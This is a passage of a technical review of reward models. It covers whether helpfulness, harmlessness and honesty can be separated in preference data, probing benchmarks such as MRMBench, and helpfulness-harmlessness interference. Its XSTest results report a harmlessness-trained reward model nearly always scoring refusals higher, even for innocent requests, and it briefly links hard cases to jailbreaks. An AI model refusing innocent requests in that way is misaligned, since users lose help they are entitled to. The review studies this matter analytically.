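| Rotation | First | Second | Third | Sum | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 60° | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2.45 |
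| 90° | 1 | 2.73 | −0.73 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 180° | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |

A developer who recovered the wrong solution could do harm by changing the weights. Suppose the true considerations are a, b and c, where a is helpfulness, and the half-turn produces the recovered version. The first recovered consideration is then −a/3 + 2b/3 + 2c/3. If the developer mistook this for helpfulness and gave it all the weight, training would reward replies for being less helpful. Equal weights are always safe, because the recovered considerations have the correct sum. Drago and colleagues also prove that weights close enough to equal produce Pareto-optimal behaviour, meaning that no alternative is better on one consideration without being worse on another.

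The rotation result depends partly on how the model measures conflict. When one reply is better by (3, 0, 0), the considerations don't conflict, but the model gives "incomparable" a 35% chance because the spread depends on the size of the differences and not their signs. If raters called replies incomparable only when each was better on something, they would treat (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) differently, and the rotation would show up in the data. Drago and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that four answers can separate only a limited number of considerations under any model. None of this helps with ordinary preference data, in which raters have to choose one of the replies.

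### When raters apply different criteria

So far all the raters have used the same weights. When raters use different weights, the reward model has to combine their judgments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or mood. When developers pool the two parts of HH-RLHF, the hidden context is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

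Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks replies by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other replies. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that can assign any score to any reply, and a small penalty on large scores. At the best fit, a reply's actual wins equal its predicted wins plus a small term from the penalty. The predicted wins and the penalty term both rise with the reply's score, so replies that win more often get higher scores.

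The Borda count can rank replies differently from their average utility. Suppose that 60% of raters judge three replies by helpfulness and 40% by harmlessness, and that each rater always picks the better reply by their own criterion. The table gives two versions of the harmlessness ratings.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, version 1 | Harmlessness, version 2 | Borda count | Average utility, version 1 | Average utility, version 2 |
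|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Partial answer | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In version 2, the full answer is quite harmful and the partial answer has the highest average utility, but the reward model still scores the full answer highest. The comparisons are the same in both versions because they depend only on the order of the replies under each criterion. They are not enough to determine which version is true, so no training method could always find the reply with the highest average utility from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general.

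Average utility gives more weight to strong preferences, which can protect a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The grants matter a great deal to the few who need them, but the Borda count favours leaving them out. The researchers also point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so average utility is not necessarily the better standard.

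The two rankings agree if hidden context shifts the utility of each reply by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution. This reasonably describes careless mistakes but not competing criteria, because a criterion that counts against a full answer also counts in favour of a refusal, so the shifts aren't independent. Most prompts in HH-RLHF give some indication of which criterion applies, so the difficult cases are those that raise both helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues link these cases to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful replies from an assistant).

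Pooled comparisons contain some evidence of the separate criteria. In the example, the full answer beats the partial answer 60% of the time, and the partial answer beats the refusal 60% of the time. If both results came from a single Bradley–Terry score, the full answer would beat the refusal 69% of the time. It actually wins 60% of the time, so a single score cannot account for all three results.

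*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that such traces can sometimes be enough. It considered two types of rater, each following a different Bradley–Terry model, and comparisons that aren't labelled by type. With at least five items, the win rates determine both sets of scores, except in rare special cases, though not which set belongs to which type. Five items give ten win rates and nine unknowns: four relative scores for each type and the share of raters who belong to the first. Four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns.

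This is consistent with the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which allows for raters of any kind. Zhang and colleagues assume exactly two types of rater, whose choices follow the logistic function exactly. If the function had a slightly different shape, the same win rates would imply different scores. Their method also requires accurate win rates for every pair among the same five replies, while a typical preference dataset has one judgment per pair.

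Asking raters to choose the best of three replies reveals more than asking them to compare two. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which people value replies differently, but someone who likes one cautious reply may tend to like other cautious replies too. The paper proves that choices among three replies can reveal these correlations, while comparisons between pairs can't. Suppose two of the three replies are cautious and nearly identical, the third is bold, and half of the raters prefer caution. Every pair splits the raters evenly, as it would if all three replies were unrelated and equally popular. But when raters choose among all three, the bold reply gets half the votes and each cautious one gets a quarter, whereas three unrelated, equally popular replies would get a third each. The correlations show which replies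 appeal to the same people, but not why. Inferring the considerations from the correlations is factor analysis, so it has the same rotation problem.

### Assumptions that get around the problem

How people choose also affects what comparisons can reveal. Knox and colleagues compared two possible rules for how people judge short stretches of an agent's behaviour. The standard rule assumes that people add up the rewards the agent earns, while the alternative assumes that they judge regret, which is how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available ones. Unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour, but comparisons based on summed rewards sometimes are not. Regret also predicted real people's choices better in a simple driving-style game. The two rules predict the same choices between complete replies to the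 same prompt, so the difference matters little for chat assistants. But other assumptions about how people choose, or information from outside the comparisons, could make it possible to identify the separate considerations.

One possibility is that people have strict priorities. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, assume that a second consideration matters only when two options are nearly equal on the first, much as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match:

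P(A over B) = P₁(A better) + P₁(no significant difference) × P₂(A better)

P₁ and P₂ are probabilities based on the first and second considerations alone, and a difference is significant if it exceeds a threshold. Such priorities can produce cycles that no single score can explain. Suppose safety decides between two replies when their safety scores differ by more than one point, and helpfulness decides otherwise. Reply X has 2.4 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, Y has 3 and 3, and Z has 3.6 and 1. X beats Y and Y beats Z on helpfulness, because each pair differs by only 0.6 points in safety. But Z beats X on safety, where they differ by 1.2 points. Replacing the two considerations with rotated mixtures of them would generally change which pairs fall within the threshold, so the choices can help to tell the considerations apart.

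Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to about 2.45 million preferences inferred from decisions about which US patients received donated livers. The first consideration it recovered depended almost entirely on need, measured by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and the second almost entirely on benefit, measured by the extra days a patient would gain from one. In the fitted model, no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. This matches US practice, in which organs are offered by need and doctors may then decline them in the hope of a more beneficial match. In a single-score model, by contrast, about 1.6 days of benefit offset each day of need, however large the difference in need.

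However, the researchers had calculated need and benefit beforehand, so the method only had to find how decisions depended on them. They also did not prove that strict priorities always allow the considerations to be identified. If raters trade considerations off smoothly, a model with strict priorities could find a division that isn't there.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that people judge by a weighted sum of several rewards, and aim to recover the Pareto-optimal trade-offs between them. They show that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of rewards, and that halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Although they describe the rewards as hidden, their proof treats the rewards' values as known and fits the weights to them by logistic regression. The theorem therefore covers the easy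 case, where someone has already measured the considerations. The proof also assumes that the options differ in enough independent ways.

Developers can also collect ratings under different instructions. Suppose raters who give safety twice the weight of helpfulness are evenly split between replies A and B, while raters who weigh the two equally favour A by one point. This gives two equations:

Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ = 0

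Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 1

The solution is Δ₁ = 2 and Δ₂ = −1, which are the true differences. Drago and colleagues agree that telling raters which weights to use resolves the ambiguity, but they think it is a lot to ask of raters, who must score each consideration before combining the scores. Asking about one criterion at a time is easier.

Either way, the developer must know which instructions each rater received, and the raters must follow them. If the second group had actually given safety a weight of 1.5, it would have favoured A by only half a point. The developer would then calculate differences of 1 and −0.5, half their true size. Such errors are likely in practice. In the face-ranking study by Mannering and colleagues, attractiveness influenced people told to judge only fidelity.

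Pretraining, the stage in which the underlying language model learns from large amounts of text, may also help reward models separate the considerations. People discuss rudeness, danger and factual error as different things in that text, so the model may represent them separately before it sees any ratings. The ratings would then only have to determine how much each consideration counts. Some evidence suggests that reward models keep much of what they learn in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports consistent differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama language models and those built on Google's Gemma models. The differences were already present in the probabilities that the original language models gave to words. They also appeared in new reward models that the researchers trained on different base models while controlling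 for the source and amount of preference data.

But useful features alone are not enough to separate the considerations. Drago and colleagues' theorem already assumes that the developer has the right features, possibly from pretraining, and the considerations remain ambiguous because many combinations of those features fit the data. To get back to the easy case, the developer must also know which combinations correspond to honesty, helpfulness and so on, for example from labelled examples. Those combinations must cover everything raters care about and keep their meaning while training on the comparisons changes the network. The separation would then come from pretraining and the labels, so two developers with the same ratings but different base models could end up with different considerations.

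## Can helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities be read out of a reward model?

Probes are the usual way to look for the separate representations that pretraining may provide. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only test for qualities that someone has already named.

### How a probe works

A typical probing study has four steps:

1. Researchers freeze the reward model, so that nothing they do afterwards changes it.
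2. They run each prompt and reply through the model and record h, the representation at the last token.
3. They train a linear classifier to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from h.
4. They measure how often the classifier is right about new replies, and compare this with suitable baselines.

With two classes, the probe estimates the chance that a reply is harmless as σ(v·h + c), where v is a list of learned weights and c is a constant. The reward head, w·h + b, also takes a weighted sum of the same h, but w is learned from overall preferences, while v is learned from labels for a single attribute. Researchers usually keep the probe linear because a more flexible one could learn to compute the attribute on its own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can even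 find patterns in noise.

One baseline is the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. If 82% of the replies have the same label, a probe with 80% accuracy does worse than this baseline. Another baseline is the same probe trained on the language model the reward model was built from, which shows how much of the information that model already contained.

A probe's labels also limit what it can identify. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses linear probes to predict which reply people preferred overall. The paper acknowledges that such probes cannot identify individual factors such as refusal or verbosity.

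### Six attributes in MRMBench

Huo and colleagues tested for six qualities in MRMBench, the largest set of attribute probes for reward models. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that grades replies from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm). The other labels are human ratings from HelpSteer, on a scale of 0 to 4. Each task has an easy version, which groups the ratings into two classes, and a hard version, which groups them into three.

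| Attribute | Easy classes | Hard classes | Largest easy class in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0; 1–3 | 0; 1; 2–3 | 53.1% |
| Helpfulness | 0–2; 3–4 | 0–1; 2; 3–4 | 58.2% |
| Correctness | 0–2; 3–4 | 0–2; 3; 4 | 60.4% |
| Coherence | 0–3; 4 | 0–2; 3; 4 | 68.2% |
| Complexity | 0–2; 3–4 | 0–1; 2; 3–4 | 86.6% |
| Verbosity | 0–2; 3–4 | 0–1; 2; 3–4 | 75.2% |

Each probe was trained in one pass over about 10,000 to 15,000 replies. The test sets had 1,000 replies for harmlessness and 1,038 for each of the other attributes. The next table covers some of the 35 models and gives the average accuracy on both versions, followed by the accuracy of each easy probe.

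| Model | Easy average | Hard average | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 68.9 | 87.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 67.0 | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 78.4 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 75.2 | 62.0 | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
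| UltraRM-13B | 74.4 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat (baseline) | 73.5 | 59.8 | 78.1 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 86.4 | 80.5 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 74.4 | 44.4 | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 69.2 | 57.8 | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 74.2 |

The paper's text gives GPM's hard average as 64.5, but GPM's six scores average 67.0, and 64.5 is the average for QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2. The last five scores published for UltraRM seem to be shifted by one column. As printed, they give it 90.9% on coherence, 18 points above any other model. The table here moves them back.

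Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, but none does well on every attribute. The harmlessness results support the first conclusion. GPM's probe made 91 errors in 1,000 replies, compared with 196 for the LLaMA-3.1 baseline. UltraRM scored 54.5%, compared with 78.1% for its baseline, which seems to show that a reward model can also lose information about harm.

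### Probes that may always give the same answer

Another possible explanation for UltraRM's result is that each probe always gave the most common answer. This would explain why UltraRM, RM-Gemma-2B and a third reward model built on OpenLLaMA have almost identical scores in the table on all six attributes, although they come from different model families. It would also fit the helpfulness scores, since RM-Gemma-2B gets 71.7% on both versions and the "helpful" class contains the same ratings, 3 and 4, in both. The paper gives class sizes only for the training data, so the class shares in the test data are an inference.

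If the inference is right, always giving the same answer would score 90.9% on complexity, 82.2% on verbosity and about 72.6% on coherence. The best scores among the 35 models are 91.2%, 82.2% and 72.7%. By this measure, these three tasks provide almost no evidence that the qualities can be read out of a reward model. Only three models clearly beat the constant answer on helpfulness, and only two on correctness. On harmlessness, however, most models score far above the constant answer's 54.5%.

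This problem is hard to see from the easy average. RM-Gemma-2B scores five points above its baseline, even though its probes seem to have learned nothing. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B has the highest easy average, about six points above a constant answer, and nearly all of that lead comes from harmlessness.

A probe can also detect helpfulness and still score below the constant answer. If 72% of replies are helpful, a probe that correctly classifies 70% of the helpful replies and 70% of the unhelpful ones has an accuracy of 70%, while always answering "helpful" has an accuracy of 72%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, is 70% for this probe and 50% for the constant answer.

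A constant answer also does not show that the information is missing, because the probe may not have had enough training. Training for harmlessness took a single pass through the data, or about 95 updates. Another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 67.3% on the easy harmlessness task but 79.3% on the hard one. Merging two of the hard probe's three classes could only remove errors, so a probe on the same representation should be able to score at least 79.3% on the easy task. The low score probably reflects how the probe was trained, and UltraRM's may too.

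Reward-model training may also make a quality harder for such a probe to find without removing it from the model. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained a reward model on 1,000 comparisons that rewarded politeness in medical advice. The average angle between its last-token representations of sound and harmful advice fell from about 28° to 4°, but the model still scored the sound advice higher in about 90% of test pairs. A probe would need larger weights to detect the smaller difference.

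Some of the hard results probably come from a technical fault. Ten models score between 17.0% and 21.5% on coherence, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. The same ten have the lowest scores on correctness and complexity. Inconsistent labels in one batch of runs would be a more natural explanation than ten models actually being worse than chance at judging coherence.

### What the baselines show

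Huo and colleagues contradict themselves about their baselines. In the main text, and again in the AAAI conference version, they write that they trained five baselines as reward models on preference data. But in appendix captions, they describe the baselines as "not trained on preference data".

The captions are more likely to be right, because the baselines have the names of ordinary public language models and the main text contrasts LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model built from it using preference data. In that case, harmlessness could be read out with 80.4% accuracy from a model with no reward-model training, and training it into GPM added about 10 points. If the baselines did have reward-model training, the gap reflects only a difference in data or method. Even if the captions are right, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct had some preference training, since Meta used human preferences to turn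 it into an assistant. Huo and colleagues matched the baselines to the reward models by size but not always by origin, so the two groups also differ in other ways.

*JudgeBreak* provides further evidence that ordinary language models contain much of this information. It trained linear probes on Qwen3-32B, a general language model, to predict which of two texts people preferred. Across 95 tests of creative writing, summarisation, safety and other tasks, the probes averaged 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or prompted judge. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples, so this result does not show that Qwen3-32B is the better judge.

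### Do the probes predict what happens in training?

To test whether probe accuracy matters in practice, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two language models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons. They used each reward model to train the same assistant. For each of six attributes, they correlated accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench with how often the trained assistant's replies beat those of its starting version. All six correlations were above 0.8. For overall quality, the average MRMBench score correlated at 0.89 with the win rate, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench, a standard benchmark that tests whether reward models rank pairs of replies correctly.

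However, with only ten models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. More data may also improve every probe and every win rate together, in which case the coherence probe could predict coherence without any special connection to it. A stronger test would be whether each probe predicts its own attribute better than the other five probes do.

Huo and colleagues also propose a method called inference-time probing, which is meant to show which attributes a reward model relies on for a particular reply. They group the representations of labelled replies and calculate the centre of each group, called a centroid. They then measure the distance from a new reply's representation to each centroid:

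distance = ‖h − centroid‖

They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centroids, for example, as a sign that the score depends on harmlessness. A question about making a pipe bomb produced this result. But the harmlessness centroids come from a safety dataset and the others from *HelpSteer*, so the distance may just reflect the topic. The distance also counts every direction in h equally, including directions that the reward head gives no weight.

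The distances did help with training. Huo and colleagues discarded any reply more than 140 units from every centroid because they expected the reward model's score for it to be less reliable. The resulting assistant had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of replies at random. The method worked almost as well with one centroid for each attribute (63.0%) as with two (63.5%). A single centroid cannot distinguish helpful replies from unhelpful ones, so the benefit probably comes from removing unusual replies. The improvement doesn't show which considerations affected the score.

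### Information that the score may not use

A reward model's score does not necessarily depend on the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a probe can rely on features that a language model doesn't use to choose its next word. When they switched off such features for a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, the probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next word never changed. Switching off the features that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and barely affected the probe. This result follows partly from how they chose the features, since they excluded those that contributed to both. The separation was also less clear for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features changed the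 next word in 25% of cases.

One way to test for use is concept erasure, which removes what the probe found and measures the effect. The simplest version deletes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction v:

h′ = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

At the last layer of a reward model, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. The score falls by (h·v)(w·v) / (v·v), which is zero for every reply if w and v are at right angles. Researchers can also erase the information at an earlier layer and let the rest of the network run. (Switching off individual neurons, as Tanwar and Atanasova did, is a related test.)

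Erasure can mislead about whether a reward model uses a quality and whether that quality can still be read out. In the earlier example with entries for helpfulness, safety and their weighted total, the head reads only the total, so erasing the helpfulness entry changes no scores, even though helpfulness contributes to the total. A new probe can still recover helpfulness by subtracting twice the safety rating from the total.

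After the first erasure, replies A and B are (0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 5). Erasing this second direction, (0, −2, 1), changes them to (0, 2.2, 4.4) and (0, 2.4, 4.8), and the model predicts that 60% of people will prefer B. If the total had left out only helpfulness, the scores would have been 2 and 4, and the prediction would have been 88%. So the erasure understates the effect of helpfulness and also changes the safety ratings.

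*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that deleting single directions in real reward models reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of a reply. Other faults did not correspond closely to any one direction.

### Is the probe reading the right quality?

A probe that predicts a quality may be detecting something else that usually accompanies it. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.853 in *HelpSteer*. If both ratings were normally distributed and each split the replies in half, a probe that detected correctness perfectly, but not helpfulness, would still get about 83% of the helpfulness labels right. The best helpfulness probe in MRMBench scored 75.3%, so these results do not show that reward models represent helpfulness separately.

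Harmlessness has a similar problem. One harmful example in MRMBench is about tracking another person's location, and one harmless example is about taking brownies to a school cake drive. A probe could do fairly well by recognising dangerous topics, without judging what the reply says about them.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how badly a probe can fail when its training examples don't separate two things. Its truth probe was trained on cases in which a language model was supposed to tell the truth, so the true answer was always the answer the task called for. When the task called for a false answer, the probe had an AUC near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on both kinds of case had an AUC of 1.000. The information was present, but the first set of examples could not distinguish the true answer from the one the task called for.

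The remedy is to include examples in which one quality varies while another stays the same, such as replies that are equally correct but differ in helpfulness. Comparing two replies to the same prompt also removes differences of topic. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a method that would also solve the class-balance problem. The method subtracts one reply's representation from the other's and gives the probe each difference twice, once with its sign reversed and the opposite label. Half of the examples then have each label, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

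Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, which check whether a probe is powerful enough to learn arbitrary labels. Researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity. If the random labels for complexity had the same proportions as the real ones, a probe that always gave the most common label would score about 90.9% on both, and its selectivity would be close to zero. Control tasks do not separate helpfulness from correctness, because random labels remove the connection to both.

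### Honesty

MRMBench has no honesty task. Its closest attribute is correctness, but people can be honestly mistaken or mislead others with true statements. A reward model scores text from another system without access to what that system internally represented as true. At most, the reward model's representation could show whether a reply's claims are false and whether the confidence expressed in the reply is justified.

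Some information about factual accuracy does reach the last token. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer benchmark, tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the most accurate of four replies. Puri and Prakash report 84.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 80.1% for a similar model built on Qwen3-8B, compared with 25% for guessing. The score is a linear function of h, so the reward head is a direction that tends to separate accurate replies from inaccurate ones. But the head may be responding to other qualities that accompany accuracy. Some of the wrong replies came from models told to make subtle errors, and *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models had more trouble with natural mistakes.

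ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads, has one for honesty, which learned from GPT-4's honesty ratings in UltraFeedback (*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, 2026). *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected, reports that the honesty and safety scores correlated at 0.863 across 1,600 replies from HH-RLHF. The post also describes linear probes trained on ArmoRM's representation. The probe for the truthfulness head predicted whether that head's own score was above the median, and was right 90.3% of the time. But the score is already a linear function of the representation, so a linear probe was almost certain to succeed. As the post acknowledges, this result does not show that the representation contains truthfulness itself.

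Research on language models gives mixed evidence for a general honesty signal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites Marks and Tegmark, who found a linear direction for truth that carried over between different kinds of fact. It also cites later research in which probes trained on one task worked on similar tasks but failed on different ones, which suggests that language models represent several notions of truth. A reward model built on such a language model might therefore detect a false date but not a flawed argument.

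It also matters which tokens a probe reads. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found information about truthfulness concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. A reward model, however, computes its score only from the activations at the last token. If a probe succeeded on the answer tokens but failed on the last one, the network might have detected a false claim without using that information in the score.

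## Does the score use each quality separately?

Researchers can test what a reward model's score depends on by comparing the scores of different replies, or by changing the network's internal activity.

### Which qualities affect the score

*SEAL* applied something like policy capturing to reward models instead of people. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the replies in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then regressed the reward models' scores on these features, with a separate baseline for each prompt, so each weight estimates how much a feature adds to the score. They dropped any feature that the others predicted too well, because its weight would be unreliable.

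OpenAssistant, an open-source project, trained one reward model on three datasets of answers and summaries, and another on the same datasets plus HH-RLHF. The second model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2. The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If the scores reflected only general quality, the two weights would be unlikely to move in opposite directions, so the score seems to respond to harmlessness in particular.

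The evidence for helpfulness is weaker. When the researchers regressed the change in scores between the two models on the features, harmlessness had an effect in both preferred and rejected replies, but helpfulness only in rejected ones. GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two replies in 73% of pairs, so these weights are based on a minority of the data.

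Even after training on HH-RLHF, the second model scored the rejected reply higher than the preferred one in 26% of pairs. The human choice may be questionable in some of these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of the pairs that both models got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. But style also affected the score. After another language model reworded a sample of replies, the error rate rose from 26% to 29%. A more positive tone in the rejected reply, or a less positive one in the preferred reply, raised the odds of a new error by 12% to 13%.

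A score can also penalise things that merely accompany a bad quality. When Christian and colleagues scored every token as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, some words for minority groups ranked near the bottom, next to slurs. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in rejected replies, and that harmlessness training therefore teaches the model to penalise the words themselves.

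None of these results shows how the network calculates the score. A regression would give helpfulness and safety separate weights even if the network represented only their total, as in the earlier example.

### Do good judges of helpfulness do worse on harmlessness?

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares different reward models to look for a trade-off between judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness. Its benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs of replies to real users' prompts, covering 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4's ratings determined which reply in each pair was better. Among the top ten models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard for a reward model to judge both well.

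The trade-off disappears when weaker models are included. Across all 19 models in the published results, average scores on the two goals correlate at about +0.77. Looking only at the best models can create a negative correlation, because a model that is mediocre on one goal must be very good on the other to get into the top ten.

The result also depends on the test. For the ten models with the highest overall scores, the rank correlation is about −0.67 when a model must score one good reply above several worse ones, but +0.08 when it compares only two replies. Several of the ten are ordinary chat models that Zhou and colleagues prompted to act as judges, and such models sometimes gave neutral answers about harmful material because of their own safety training. A low harmlessness score may therefore reflect reluctance to judge. The models also differ in training data and design, so a reliable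 trade-off across models would not show that the two goals conflict inside any one model.

### Reward models trained on one goal or both

Tanwar and Atanasova made a more controlled comparison by training their own reward models. They started from three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and three sizes of SmolLM2, a newer family of small models. They trained three reward models from each: a helpful specialist on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a harmless specialist on the harmlessness part, and a mixed model on both. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 54 reward models.

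The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons that each model ordered correctly when tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. The shortfall is the two specialists' average percentage minus the mixed model's percentage.

| Base model | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Mixed model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 3.5 |
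| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 5.9 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 1.0 |

The mixed model did worse in every row. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this to interference between the two goals. They also tested the models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks. The next table gives the average accuracy on five of those tasks, where guessing would score 50%, along with a measure called retention.

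| Task | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Mixed model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Hard: ordinary instructions | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 | 0.958 |
| LLMBar Neighbor: superficially helpful replies | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.238 |
| Do Not Answer: requests to refuse | 11.2 | 88.7 | 31.2 | 0.326 |
| XSTest: requests to refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 0.864 |
| XSTest: innocent requests that sound alarming | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 | 0.677 |

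On XSTest, the harmless specialist nearly always scored the refusal higher, even when the request was innocent, and the helpful specialist nearly always scored it lower. Averaged over the two halves of XSTest, the specialists' accuracy was 52% and 51%, no better than guessing, while the mixed model's was 75%. So training on both goals taught the model something about when to refuse that neither specialist had learned.

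The harmless specialist also did better than the helpful one on LLMBar tasks where the wrong reply looks helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. But the harmless specialist chose the worse reply 84% of the time on AlpacaEval Hard. It may instead have learned to score detailed, polished replies lower, which would help whenever the polished reply is wrong.

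### What retention measures

Tanwar and Atanasova introduced retention to measure how much of the specialists' behaviour survives in the mixed model:

retention = (items that the mixed model and at least one specialist get right) / (items that at least one specialist gets right)

It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. The researchers interpret these figures as evidence that the specialists' behaviour transfers poorly to the mixed model.

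However, when the specialists are near-opposites, almost every item is answered correctly by at least one of them. On Do Not Answer, their accuracies add up to 99.9%, so together they could cover nearly the whole test. If they covered all of it, retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy. Retention is in fact 0.326, and the mixed model's accuracy is 31.2%, so retention adds little to accuracy on such tasks. Retention also counts items that the specialists got right by luck. On a two-choice test, a mixed model that guessed at random would have a retention of about 0.5, whatever the specialists had learned.

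Comparing the mixed model with the specialist for each goal is more informative. The mixed model averaged 50.3% on the helpfulness tasks, compared with 51.3% for the helpful specialist. It scored 60.6% on the harmlessness tasks, compared with 70.8% for the harmless specialist, so nearly all of the loss was on harmlessness.

### Unequal data and small models

The imbalance in the training data may explain part of this pattern. The mixed models learned from nearly three helpfulness comparisons for each harmlessness comparison, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not train a version on equal amounts of each. They also kept the saved version of each model with the best validation accuracy, which would have favoured helpfulness again if the validation data had the same proportions as the training data.

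Bai and colleagues had already varied the proportions in 2022. They kept the total at about 42,000 comparisons and changed the share of each goal in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one goal scored far below chance on the other, so the goals conflict even when the datasets are the same size. But the proportions mattered less for larger models. In another experiment, they used all the data and changed the weight λ on harmlessness in the loss:

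L_total = L_helpfulness + λ·L_harmlessness

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

The conflict also seems to be specific to helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training data, their large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. They suspected that larger models learn both qualities better because they are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. The XSTest results fit this explanation, since the mixed models had to learn the same distinction.

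It is unclear how far the interference in Tanwar and Atanasova's models applies to larger ones. The shortfall drops from 6.1 points to 1.0 as SmolLM2 gets bigger, but there is no such trend for GPT-2. The largest SmolLM2 model has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Bai and colleagues' largest model.

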